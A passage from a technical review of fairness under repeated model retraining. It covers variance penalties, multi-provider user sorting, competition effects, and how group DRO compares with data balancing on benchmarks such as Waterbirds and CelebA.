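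This shows only that the guarantee is missing. The objective still has a single lowest point, at about 0.07, and the data in the example never change, so retraining would return the same model every time. Jin and colleagues give stronger evidence in an appendix, where retraining with the variance penalty failed to settle in a simulation at every penalty strength they tried.

Their first two replacements penalise the square of the losses themselves:

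- The *group penalty* minimises the average loss plus s times the average of the squared group losses, weighted by group shares.
- The *individual penalty* minimises the average loss plus s times the average of each person's squared loss. It does not need group labels.

Here s is the strength of the penalty, which the paper calls ρ. A loss is never negative, so squaring a convex loss gives another convex function. But the difference between two convex losses need not be convex, so the variance penalty may not be convex either.

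The individual penalty resembles robust training with an uncertainty ball. It weights each example's gradient by 1 + 2s × loss, so harder examples count for more, but no example drops out. Like the ball, it may concentrate on hard examples in a group that is already well served. When everyone in a group has the same loss, the two penalties are identical.

The third replacement is delayed reweighting. The first round uses average-loss training. In later rounds, each person's weight is 1 + s × their group's loss under the previous model. Jin and colleagues point out that this takes less computation than robust training, since the developer does not have to search for a worst case.

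In the paper's ±1 example, the group penalty with s = 1 produces models of −0.087, −0.037 and −0.016, which approach 0 without oscillating. It reaches the same fair end state as exact robust training, but more slowly.

But the objective still depends on the group shares when the group penalty is added. In the 90/10 toy model from the first section, where average-loss training gives 0.1 and group DRO gives 0.5, the group penalty gives 0.19 at strength s = 1 and 0.28 at s = 5, and it never exceeds about 0.32 at any strength. A small group therefore still counts for less than a large one, and can count for even less if it shrinks.

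The table shows the effect on disparity amplification for the earlier ±1 example with retention e^(−loss), measured as the factor by which a small share gap grows each round.

| | Equal numbers of newcomers | Newcomers split as current users do |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss retraining | 1.10 | 1.74 |
| Group penalty, s = 1 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Exact robust retraining | 0.37 | 1.00 |

When equal numbers of newcomers join each group, a penalty strength of just 0.05 is enough to close the gap. This is an advantage because such a mild penalty changes the model little. But if newcomers join in proportion to the groups' current shares, the gap grows at any penalty strength.

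### Why a stronger penalty has a weaker guarantee

Jin and colleagues prove that retraining on their objectives converges to a single fixed point if

ε × (1 + B/γ) < 1.

Here ε must also limit how strongly the next round's data depend on the current data. B is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the new objective can change. Let M be the largest possible loss and G the largest possible slope of the loss. Then:

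- B = (2sM + 1)β + 2sG² for either penalty
- B = (sM + 1)β for delayed reweighting

B grows with s, so with a stronger fairness penalty, the proof covers only weaker reactions from users. Squared losses change faster than the losses themselves, so a given change in the data can move the best model further. The proof accounts for this but ignores any extra curvature that the penalty adds, so γ stays the same.

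For groups at ±1, squared loss and models between −1 and 1, M and G are both 4, and β and γ are both 2. The condition then allows these values of ε.

| Strength s | Either penalty: ε below | Delayed reweighting: ε below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.045 |

The first row comes from the condition for average-loss retraining, which Jin and colleagues assume throughout. With an ε of 0.02, moving the model by a full unit could shift the shares by at most one percentage point, a limit few products would reliably meet. The extended version adds a result for training on finite samples, which halves the limit on ε.

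The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the paper's ±1 example, the group penalty converges with ε = 1, although the condition allows only 0.038. The guarantee for the penalties is therefore very cautious, and retraining may still settle when ε exceeds the limit.

For delayed reweighting, the theorem fails as stated. Suppose the groups at ±1 have fixed shares of 60% and 40%, and nothing the developer does changes the data. The theorem's condition then holds at any strength, because ε can be as small as one likes. With s = 2, the first model is the average-loss model, 0.2. Group losses are then 0.64 and 1.44, so people at +1 get a weight of 2.28 and people at −1 a weight of 3.88. The next model is

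(0.6 × 2.28 − 0.4 × 3.88) / (0.6 × 2.28 + 0.4 × 3.88) ≈ −0.06.

The models after that are 0.28, −0.17 and 0.40, and the process ends up alternating between about 0.76 and −0.62. The proof treats the previous round's losses as constants, but they change whenever the model does. The group penalty does not rely on the previous round's losses, and on the same data its model reaches 0.08 in the first round and stays there.

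As s grows without limit, delayed reweighting also produces the ±0.2 swing in the paper's example against robust training. Each group's weight then becomes proportional to its share times its last loss. From a model of 0.2, these products are 0.6 × 0.64 and 0.4 × 1.44, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 and the next model is −0.2. At any finite s, the swing in that example shrinks because the change in shares partly offsets the change in weights. The larger s is, the more slowly the swing shrinks.

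### Does a stronger penalty narrow the loss gap?

On fixed data, increasing s moves the model towards the group with the higher loss. With repeated retraining, changing s also changes the population, so different values of s are harder to compare.

Jin and colleagues prove that a stronger group penalty never widens the loss gap at the fixed point for two groups when only their shares change. They assume that the larger group always has the lower loss and that, starting from the same population, a model with a larger loss gap leads to a larger share gap in the next round.

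The second assumption is reasonable if users leave because of errors. The first can fail, because a majority may be harder to predict than a minority, and a strong enough intervention could reverse which group has the higher loss. The result also does not extend to people whose values change. Jin and colleagues give the example of a minority that adopts mainstream tastes once it becomes small enough. A weaker fairness term could then end with a smaller loss gap because the minority has become more like everyone else, an outcome few people would call fairer.

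A second theorem estimates the improvement when s is small:

reduction in loss gap ≈ 2s × α(A) × α(B) × loss gap × C.

C is large when the groups pull the model in different directions and small when the average loss is sharply curved. In the 90/10 toy model, C is 2, so a strength of 0.1 reduces the loss gap from 0.80 to about 0.77. The formula counts only the direct effect on the model, so the total improvement would be larger if a smaller loss gap also made the shares more equal.

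For a given loss gap, the penalty shrinks with the product of the two groups' shares, which is 0.25 for equal groups, 0.09 for a 90/10 split and about 0.01 for a 99/1 split. The penalty therefore helps a group least when it is close to disappearing. Exact robust training does not have this problem as long as the group stays inside the ball.

### Tests on synthetic, credit and image data

Jin and colleagues' first test uses 10,000 synthetic data points in two groups, with values around 0.3 and 0.7 and starting shares of 30% and 70%. After each round, a group's share moves towards a value that depends on its loss relative to the other group's, but a floor keeps each group from disappearing. Over 30 rounds, all three methods produced a smaller loss gap than average-loss retraining, but a higher average loss. The reduction in the gap was larger at s = 2 than at s = 1. Delayed reweighting appeared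 to work best.

The swing described above did not appear, because the losses were too small. With groups at ±1 and equal fixed shares, delayed reweighting keeps swinging if s is above 1. With groups at 0.3 and 0.7, the squared losses are much smaller, so s would have to exceed 25.

The second test uses the credit data and splits borrowers into two groups by age. Borrowers change some of their features in response to the classifier, and each group's loss affects its share in the next round. The researchers tried strengths of s = 1 and s = 5. The individual penalty reduced the loss gap from about 0.047 to around 0.03 and raised the average loss from roughly 0.625 to 0.65. The other two methods changed the gap by only a few ten-thousandths. Both depend on differences between group losses, which were already small. At s = 5, delayed reweighting gives a person in the worse-served group only about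 6% more weight than a person in the other group.

For the third test, Jin and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with the digits 0 to 4 in one group and 5 to 9 in the other. The methods again reduced the loss gap, and sometimes the average loss too. But at s = 0.3, the highest strength they tried, neither the group penalty nor delayed reweighting settled. This does not contradict the theorem for the penalties, because the theory does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. But it means that replacing robust training with a smoother objective does not guarantee convergence for the kind of model that most developers now use.

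Further tests in the extended version, on census income data and on three synthetic groups, show the same reduction in the loss gap. All of these tests compare the penalties with average-loss retraining, and none includes standard robust training as a baseline. The descriptions of the ten notebooks in the code repository, osu-srml's *FairPP*, don't mention robust training either. The experiments therefore support the penalties as an improvement on average-loss retraining, but they don't test whether retraining with the penalties settles more reliably or ends up fairer than robust training.

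## The case that average-loss retraining serves every group when users can choose between providers

The models so far have only one provider, so anyone who leaves goes without the service. But a speaker whom one speech recogniser often misunderstands may switch to another, which then collects that speaker's data. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study this kind of switching in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. They find that several providers, each retraining on average loss over its own users, can serve small groups better than a single provider would, even though none of them uses a robust objective.

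### How groups sort themselves between providers

In the model, each group i makes up a fixed fraction wᵢ of the population, and a fraction sᵢⱼ of its members use provider j. For each group, the fractions sᵢⱼ add up to 1 across providers, so people can move between providers but never leave the market. An extra provider whose model never changes can represent the option of using no provider.

Two things happen in each round:

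- People shift towards the providers that serve their group better. One possible rule multiplies sᵢⱼ by e^(−γ × loss), then rescales each group's fractions so that they add up to 1 again. A larger γ means that people respond more strongly to differences in loss.
- Each provider updates its model to reduce the average loss over its current users, either by retraining fully or by taking a small step in that direction.

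Neither step can raise the total loss, which for an average person is

L = sum over all groups i and providers j of wᵢ × sᵢⱼ × Rᵢ(θⱼ).

Each group's average loss falls when people switch providers while the models stay fixed. Retraining lowers each provider's average loss on its current set of users. The total loss includes badly served people whichever provider they use, so it cannot fall just because they have left one.

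### The ±1 example with two providers

Suppose the groups at +1 and −1 are equally large. Provider 1 starts with 55% of the group at +1 and 45% of the group at −1, and provider 2 has everyone else. With squared loss, full retraining and γ = 1, the two groups end up with different providers within a few rounds.

| Round | Share of the group at +1 that uses provider 1 | Provider 1's model | Provider 2's model | Average loss |
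|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 100% | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The state in which both models are at 0 is unstable, as it was with a single provider, and a small difference between the models roughly triples each round. This instability gives each group its own model, whereas with one provider it drives a group away.

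Both groups end with a loss of 0, while a single robust provider would give everyone a loss of 1. Much of this advantage comes from having two models instead of one. A single company could get the same benefit by training two models and letting people choose between them.

### Why each group ends up with one provider

Dean and colleagues prove that this kind of separation is typical. Their proof uses a curve like Saig and Rosenfeld's for a single provider, but this one gives the lowest possible total loss for each way of dividing the groups between providers. Because the curve bulges upwards, its low points are at the corners, where each group uses only one provider.

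An outcome in which each group uses only one provider is stable if every group strictly prefers its current provider and only one set of models minimises the total loss for that division of users. It is unstable if any group would do better with another provider. The outcome with the lowest total loss is therefore stable, apart from ties.

A group can remain split between providers only if each of those providers' models is the best possible for that group. A slight change in the groups' losses can break such a tie.

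The researchers also simulated a market using 2018 census data from California. Three providers predicted commute times for six racial groups, each making up between 1.2% and 61% of the population. Each provider started with about a third of every group, and each group ended up with a single provider. The total loss fell throughout, although some groups' losses rose at times. The data came from real people, but the researchers simulated their choices and did not include a robust provider for comparison.

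Some real markets are divided in a similar way. Dean and colleagues note that most music-streaming users in China use Tencent, while most in the Middle East and North Africa use Anghami. They do not claim that retraining is the main cause. Language, licensing and network effects could produce the same pattern.

### When groups have to share a provider

With fewer providers than groups, some groups must share a provider, and the result depends on which groups share. Dean and colleagues give an example with three groups and two providers. The total loss they report for the worse outcome does not follow from their formula, but their conclusion is right. The table uses groups at 0, 1 and 6, with the first two equally large. All four outcomes are stable.

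| Size of the group at 6 | Groups that share a provider | Loss at 0 | Loss at 1 | Loss at 6 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 1 and 6 | 0 | 0.83 | 16.7 | 2.05 |
| 0.5% | 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5% | 1 and 6 | 0 | 0.002 | 24.5 | 0.12 |

When the group at 6 makes up 10% of the population, the market can settle at an average loss nine times the lowest possible. The group at 1 stays with its provider because its loss is 0.83 and would rise to 1 if it switched. The group at 6 would also do worse by switching. With other group sizes and positions, the gap between a stable outcome and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

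When the group at 6 makes up only 0.5%, even the outcome with the lowest total loss serves it very badly. Giving it its own provider would help too few people to make up for the small losses to everyone else. A single provider using group DRO would choose θ = 3, for losses of 9, 4 and 9. The total loss is much higher, but the worst-served group does better than in either outcome where the groups at 1 and 6 share a provider.

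Adding providers usually helps. Dean and colleagues prove that if a provider splits into two identical halves, a small disturbance will lower the total loss, unless every group it serves already has its best possible model. In a simulation with 50 groups, they repeated this until there were 50 providers. The total loss fell, but some groups ended up with higher losses after a new provider joined. Three providers may still not be enough for the three groups in the table, because two providers could divide the group at 6 while the groups at 0 and 1 share the third.

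A fixed amount of data can support only a limited number of providers. Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020), in *Competing AI*, simulated markets in which each new user's data went only to the chosen provider. On a dataset of hand postures, one type of predictor served users best when there were 16 providers. With more than that, each provider had too little data to learn well. This particularly affects a small group, whose own provider would have little data to begin with.

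### Choosing where the providers start

A market can settle at a poor outcome, so its starting point matters. Finding the lowest total loss is a form of k-means clustering, which divides data points among k centres so that each point is close to its centre. No known algorithm solves this problem efficiently in general.

*Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users* (Bose, Curmei and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose good starting models for k services. The company first builds a service for a randomly chosen user. It then picks another user, with probability proportional to that user's loss under their best existing service, and builds the next service for them, repeating this step until it has k services.

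In the example where the group at 6 makes up 10% of the population, this method gives that group its own service at the start about 88% of the time. Picking two users at random would include someone from the group 19% of the time.

Bose and colleagues prove that, with k services, the expected total loss is at most K × (2 + log k) times the lowest possible, where K depends on how similar the users' losses are. For ordinary k-means K is 8, so the limit for two services is about 22 times the lowest possible loss. In practice the method did better than this weak guarantee. On census and film-rating data, retraining from these starting points settled faster and at a lower total loss than from the alternatives they tried.

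A second version aims for a low worst-group loss by also weighting each user by the inverse of their group's size. If the group at 6 makes up 0.5% of users and the first service is at 0, this weighting raises the chance that the second service goes to that group from 27% to 97%. This version needs group labels, and its guarantee is weaker by a factor equal to the number of groups.

When there are several models, protecting the worst-served group can have little effect on average performance. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2020) modifies the standard clustering algorithm to minimise the highest average cost of any group, and reports only a minimal increase in the overall average cost. But this method requires someone to plan all the services together, which one company can do for its own models but competing companies usually cannot.

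### Habit, lock-in and new providers

People may also stay with a provider out of habit. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person uses a habitual provider with probability τ and otherwise picks the one with the lowest loss.

In the ±1 example, suppose τ is ½ and people's habits are independent of their group. Each provider then gets three-quarters of one group and one-quarter of the other, so the models settle at ½ and −½. People whose habitual provider suits them have a loss of 0.25. The others have a loss of 0.25 half the time and 2.25 the other half, for an average of 1.25. They would be better off with a single robust provider, which would give them a loss of 1, even though the average loss across the market is 0.75.

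Narang and colleagues show that users' habits can cause harm even when one model would suit everyone. For any τ of at least ½, they construct a market in which some provider's loss over the whole population is arbitrarily high, although a model with low loss for that population exists. The provider never learns that model because it mostly sees its habitual users.

The proposed remedy is for a provider to train on examples labeled by rival models. In a simulation with census data and τ = 0.7, this raised one provider's accuracy over the whole population from about 60% to 78%, close to what training on everyone's data would achieve. The provider here knew which rival each person preferred, but the method still helped when some of that information was wrong.

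Specialisation also leaves people dependent on their current provider. Su and Dean (2024), in *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, found in another simulation with census data that adding providers made each one more accurate for its own users and less accurate for the population as a whole. This does little harm while everyone can use the provider that suits them. But if the provider at −1 in the two-provider example closed down, its users would face a loss of 4 with the remaining provider until it retrained.

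An entrant can replace a lost provider or challenge a dominant one only if it attracts its first users. Under the multiplicative switching rule, a provider with no users never gains any, because the rule multiplies its current share, which is zero. A neglected group should otherwise be easy to win. If the only provider is at +1, an entrant with a mediocre model at 0 would cut the other group's loss from 4 to 1.

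Research on market entry is mixed. In the simulations of *Competing Bandits* (2020), either existing data or reputation alone gave an established firm a substantial advantage. *Markets for Models* (2025) finds that an established firm can choose a biased model to deter a challenger. But *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) shows that a new firm can enter with limited data, even against an established firm with unlimited data, if the established firm has more to lose from damage to its reputation.

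### Providers that compete for market share

Dean and colleagues assume that each provider looks only at its current users. A provider that tries to win the most users may behave differently. Suppose the group at +1 makes up 90% of the population and the group at −1 makes up 10%. If two providers each choose the model that wins the most users, both choose +1 and each gets half the market. Either could win the whole group at −1 by moving there, but would then have only 10% of the market. The small group therefore has a loss of 4, whereas average-loss retraining would give it a provider of its own.

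Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, prove a general result for classifiers with two possible answers. Among people whom the providers cannot tell apart, a minority may need a different answer from the rest. With m providers, at least one gives the minority the correct answer if it makes up more than 1/m of these people, and none does if it makes up less. With three providers, a minority of 40% is worth serving because a provider that serves it alone gets more than a third of the users, while a minority of 20% is too small to bring in that share.

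Better data can make the market worse. In one example, three providers cannot tell their users apart, and 40% of the users need the less common answer. One provider offers that answer, so everyone can find a correct prediction. The providers then learn to divide the users into two equal halves. In one half, 40% need the less common answer for that half, and in the other, 20% do. No provider serves the smaller minority any longer, so 10% of all users can't get a correct prediction.

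### If the providers train robustly

Robust training can prevent the sorting that makes competition useful. Suppose both providers in the ±1 example use group DRO, or an uncertainty ball with a radius of 16. With the same 55/45 start, both choose a model of 0. Everyone has a loss of 1 with either provider, so nobody has a reason to switch. Losses therefore stay at 1, while average-loss retraining would have reduced them to 0 for everyone.

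One average-loss provider is enough to change this. Its model moves towards the group that is slightly more common among its users, which attracts more of that group. If the robust provider uses the ball, its model stays at 0 until that group makes up less than about 1.5% of its users. The model then moves towards the other group, and both losses approach 0.

In the three-group example, robust training can instead move the market out of a poor outcome by making a badly matched group switch providers. A group DRO provider serving the groups at 1 and 6 would choose 3.5. The group at 1 would then have a loss of 6.25, compared with a loss of 1 at the other provider. If the whole group switched, the group at 6 would have a provider to itself, and after both providers retrained, no group's loss would be above 0.25.

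There seems to be no published study of repeated retraining in a market where the providers use DRO, so these calculations are only suggestive. The closest work, *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025), shows that a market can be unfair even when each provider is fair. Suppose two lenders each wrongly reject 20% of creditworthy applicants in both of two groups. For one group, they use separate classifiers with independent errors, so only 4% of its creditworthy applicants are rejected by both. For the other group, they buy the same classifier, so both reject the same 20%. Each lender treats the groups equally, but 96% of creditworthy applicants in the first group can get a loan, compared with 80% in the second.

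In experiments with data from Lending Club, an American loan company, Gradwohl and colleagues found that making each lender's classifier fairer often made the market less fair. In the lending simulation in *Systemic Fairness* (2023), however, adding a second lender narrowed the gap between groups in how many good borrowers received a loan.

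## Whether robust training equalises performance on fixed data

The case for robust retraining depends on a single round of robust training narrowing the gap between groups. It does so in the simple ±1 example. But developers usually judge real classifiers by their error rate, and many classifiers are large enough to memorise their training data. In either case, robust training can produce nearly the same model as average-loss training, even before any users leave.

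### When every mistake counts the same

Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, a rule known as the 0–1 loss. The average loss is then the error rate, e. The worst distribution in an uncertainty ball moves as much weight as possible from the correct answers to the mistakes. With the chi-square distance and a radius of r, this raises the error rate to

e + √(r × e × (1 − e)),

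or to 100% if the formula gives more than that. The result depends only on the total number of mistakes and not on which group suffers them.

The table compares two invented classifiers on 90 people in group A and 10 in group B.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in group A | 2 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Mistakes in group B | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Overall error rate | 8% | 10% |
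| Highest group error rate | 60% | 10% |
| Worst-case error rate, r = 1 | 35% | 40% |
| Worst-case error rate, r = 9 | 89% | 100% |
| Worst-case error rate, r = 81 | 100% | 100% |

Group DRO selects classifier 2, while average-loss training and the ball at radii of 1 and 9 select classifier 1. The bound of Hashimoto and colleagues requires a radius of 81 here. At that radius, any classifier with an error rate above about 1.2% has a worst-case error rate of 100%, so the objective has the same value for both classifiers. The bound still holds, but it is uninformative because it only limits each group's error rate to at most 100%.

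Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate also has the lowest average error rate, as long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%. The result holds when the worst case is taken over any of a family of balls, including the chi-square ball.

Developers rarely train on the 0–1 loss, because it changes in jumps. They use a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Hu and colleagues show that the problem partly remains. If the model can represent any function and data is unlimited, some robust solution makes the same decisions as the most accurate classifier for the original data. With a limited model and finite data, robust training of a yes-or-no classifier has the same solution as average-loss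 training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors even more. This can change the classifier, but nothing directs the change towards a small group.

The result does not contradict the gains in Hashimoto and colleagues' classification simulation, because no linear classifier could fit both groups perfectly there, and a steeper loss can matter in that case. It also does not contradict the ±1 example, because the developer minimises the same squared loss that users experience.

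In experiments with linear classifiers on eight datasets, Hu and colleagues found that robust training against reweightings of individual examples always gave a higher ordinary error rate than average-loss training. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict income, the error rates were 15.4% for robust training and 15.3% for average-loss training. Both rose to 30.4% under the worst reweighting of the two income classes within a set limit. Training against reweightings of whole classes, which tells the method which examples belong together, reduced the worst-case error rate to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error rate to 18.7%, 3.4 points above average-loss training.

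Under repeated retraining, this failure could remove the benefit of robust training entirely. Suppose users leave at a rate equal to their group's error rate, and the developer minimises the worst-case error rate over a ball of distributions. As long as that worst-case rate stays below 100%, the developer deploys the same classifier as under average-loss retraining, so each group's share of users changes in the same way over time.

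### When the model fits every training example

A large neural network can often fit every training example perfectly. Its loss is then zero for every group and under every reweighting, so it is already optimal for both average-loss and robust training. Sagawa and colleagues found that such networks can still do badly on new examples from a small group. The training objective cannot correct this, because no error remains on the training data.

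A small change to the ±1 example shows why reweighting does not help. Let the prediction for each person in the training data be θ plus a private correction for that person. For someone new, the prediction is just θ. Training starts with everything at zero and repeatedly takes small steps to reduce the weighted squared loss. Each step changes θ by exactly the sum of the changes to the corrections, whatever weights the developer uses, so θ always equals the sum of the corrections. Once the loss reaches zero, each correction must equal that person's value minus θ. Together these conditions give

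θ = (n(A) − n(B)) / (n(A) + n(B) + 1),

where n(A) people have the value +1 and n(B) have the value −1. The weights do not appear in the formula.

With nine people in group A and one in group B, θ is 8/11, or about 0.73. The loss is zero for everyone in the training data, but 0.07 for a new member of group A and 2.98 for a new member of group B. Group DRO gives the same model, but without the private corrections it would give θ = 0 and a loss of 1 for both groups.

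For a large sample, the formula gives almost exactly the share gap, which is also the average-loss model in the original ±1 example. So if people decide whether to stay based on how the model handles new requests, group DRO with this memorising model would cause the same runaway as average-loss retraining.

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study a broad class of methods that change the weights of training examples, including group DRO. They prove that, under squared loss, these methods lead to the same or nearly the same final predictions as average-loss training, both for linear models with more parameters than examples and for very wide neural networks. They illustrate the result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. A linear model with 784 parameters ended up with the same parameter values under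 average-loss training, fixed reweighting and group DRO. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to the same one as in average-loss training, which gives the same dividing line between the classes.

The theorems assume that training continues until the loss is almost zero. Regularisation, which discourages or prevents a perfect fit, can make the weights matter again. In the example, a heavy penalty on the private corrections would bring group DRO back to a model near 0. But the penalty must be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues show that if a regularised wide network still reaches a training loss as low as ε, its predictions differ from those of average-loss training by at most about a constant times √ε.

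Discarding data changes which examples the model has to fit, whereas reweighting changes only how much each example counts in the training loss. If the developer keeps only one of the nine people in group A, the formula gives θ = 0, even though the model still fits its training data perfectly.

### Group DRO on three benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues established the standard tests of group DRO for neural networks. Each test contains a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most of the training data but fails for a small group:

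- *Waterbirds* asks whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land.
- *CelebA* asks whether a celebrity has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- *MultiNLI* asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word when the second sentence does follow.

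The table gives test accuracy in percent for models trained with standard settings and with the best settings the researchers found. The tuned models used a stronger penalty on large parameters, a shorter training run, or both.

| | Average, average-loss training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, average-loss training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
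| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Waterbirds, tuned | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA, tuned | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI, tuned | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, both methods fitted nearly all the training data, and group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. It did help on Waterbirds, so a near-perfect fit does not always erase the effect of reweighting in practice. With tuned settings, group DRO helped on all three datasets, and average accuracy fell by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. Accuracy on the worst group was still below average, but the gap on CelebA shrank from 47 points to 4.

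Regularisation works here because it prevents the model from fitting every training example, so the objective affects which ones it fits. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, average-loss training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right, while group DRO got 97.5%. Both still did well on average.

Models also overfit more on small groups. In the group DRO model with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 examples and 0.03 to that of a group with 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from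 96.6% to 93.7%. Under repeated retraining, it would give a group more priority as the group shrank. But if C is too large, small groups do better at the expense of large ones.

Each of these groups combines an answer with a background feature. No user belongs to the group "waterbirds on land", so better performance on it does not show that a product improves for a community of users.

### Whether balancing the data does as well

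Simpler methods achieved much of group DRO's advantage in these tests. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the groups. Reweighting draws examples from every group equally often. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where the task is to detect toxic comments and the groups depend on the identities mentioned. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

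| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighted groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampled groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Average-loss training reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.8% in the earlier tests, so a wider search over training settings closed most of the gap. MultiNLI was the only dataset where group DRO was clearly better than balancing. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading words there affect only a small part of the data, so balancing removes a weak pattern by throwing away or neglecting too many useful examples, while group DRO can make a less drastic correction.

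Subsampling on CelebA keeps about 3% of the training images, yet it did nearly as well as group DRO. Across all four datasets, the median time per pass through the data was five minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO. Subsampling also depended less on regularisation. When the researchers allowed only weak regularisation, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points with subsampling, 10.3 with group DRO and 12 with reweighting, as the memorising example would suggest. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a classifier that maximises its margin, discarding data to balance the groups can reduce the worst group's error when the noise has heavy tails. However, if the smallest group kept shrinking under repeated retraining, subsampling would have to discard more and more data from every other group to match it.

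Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. All the results in the table come from models with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate labelled validation set. Selecting models by average validation accuracy instead lowered mean worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for average-loss training and 14.9 for group DRO. A developer who uses a robust objective but still selects models by average accuracy can therefore lose more worst-group accuracy than the objective adds.

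In a test on medical records, however, the alternatives to average-loss training did no better for any group, with few exceptions. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions using three hospital databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. They grouped patients by age, sex, and race and ethnicity, and compared average-loss training on everyone's data with group DRO, balanced sampling, separate models for each group and selection by worst-group performance. When patients were grouped by age, the DRO models predicted hospital deaths worse than average-loss training did, especially for younger patients.

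A high loss does not always indicate a neglected group. In the largest database, 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. If a model simply gave each patient the death rate of their age group, its logistic loss would be about 0.04 for the younger group and 0.17 for the older one. Minimising the highest loss would therefore prioritise older patients even if the model had learned nothing else about either group. Pfohl and colleagues found that versions of DRO that correct for this did not consistently help. They conclude that improving care for some groups may require more data or less noisy data.

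Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, ran the widest of these comparisons, with 20 methods on 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. In their hardest setting, no group labels were available for either training or model selection, so group DRO had to treat the possible answers as its groups. Mean worst-group accuracy was:

- 59.9% for average-loss training
- 57.8% for a robust method that minimises the average loss on the worst-served fraction of the data
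- 64.5% for group DRO
- 64.3% for sampling each possible answer equally often
- 66.2% for a method that trains a network normally, then refits its last layer on balanced data.

The gains came mostly from datasets with spurious correlations or rare answers. The methods improved little on average-loss training when the main problem was that a kind of person or setting was rare in the training data, which is the case most like a shrinking group of users. In that case, refitting the last layer on balanced data made no difference, while learning the network's internal features from balanced data gained 1.1 points.

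Yang and colleagues also found a partial remedy for missing group labels, which was to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst answer class. On average, this came within 1.8 points of the best possible choice, while choosing by overall accuracy fell 15.0 points short. But higher worst-group accuracy often came with lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the model's predictions of some class were wrong, which in medicine could mean more false alarms.

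### Results since 2025

In recent work, knowing the groups still helps, generic robust methods often make little difference, and newer methods improve modestly on group DRO.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) shows a clear difference between standard DRO and group DRO in a test on the Adult income data with a shift in people's education. The smallest group, Black people with incomes above $50,000, makes up about 1% of the data. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for average-loss training, 3% for standard DRO and 56% for group DRO. Standard DRO stayed near zero at every setting tested. A new method that also allows for uncertainty about the data within each group reached 61%, and its average accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 55% for average-loss training. Robustness did not reduce average accuracy here because the test population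 differed from the training population.

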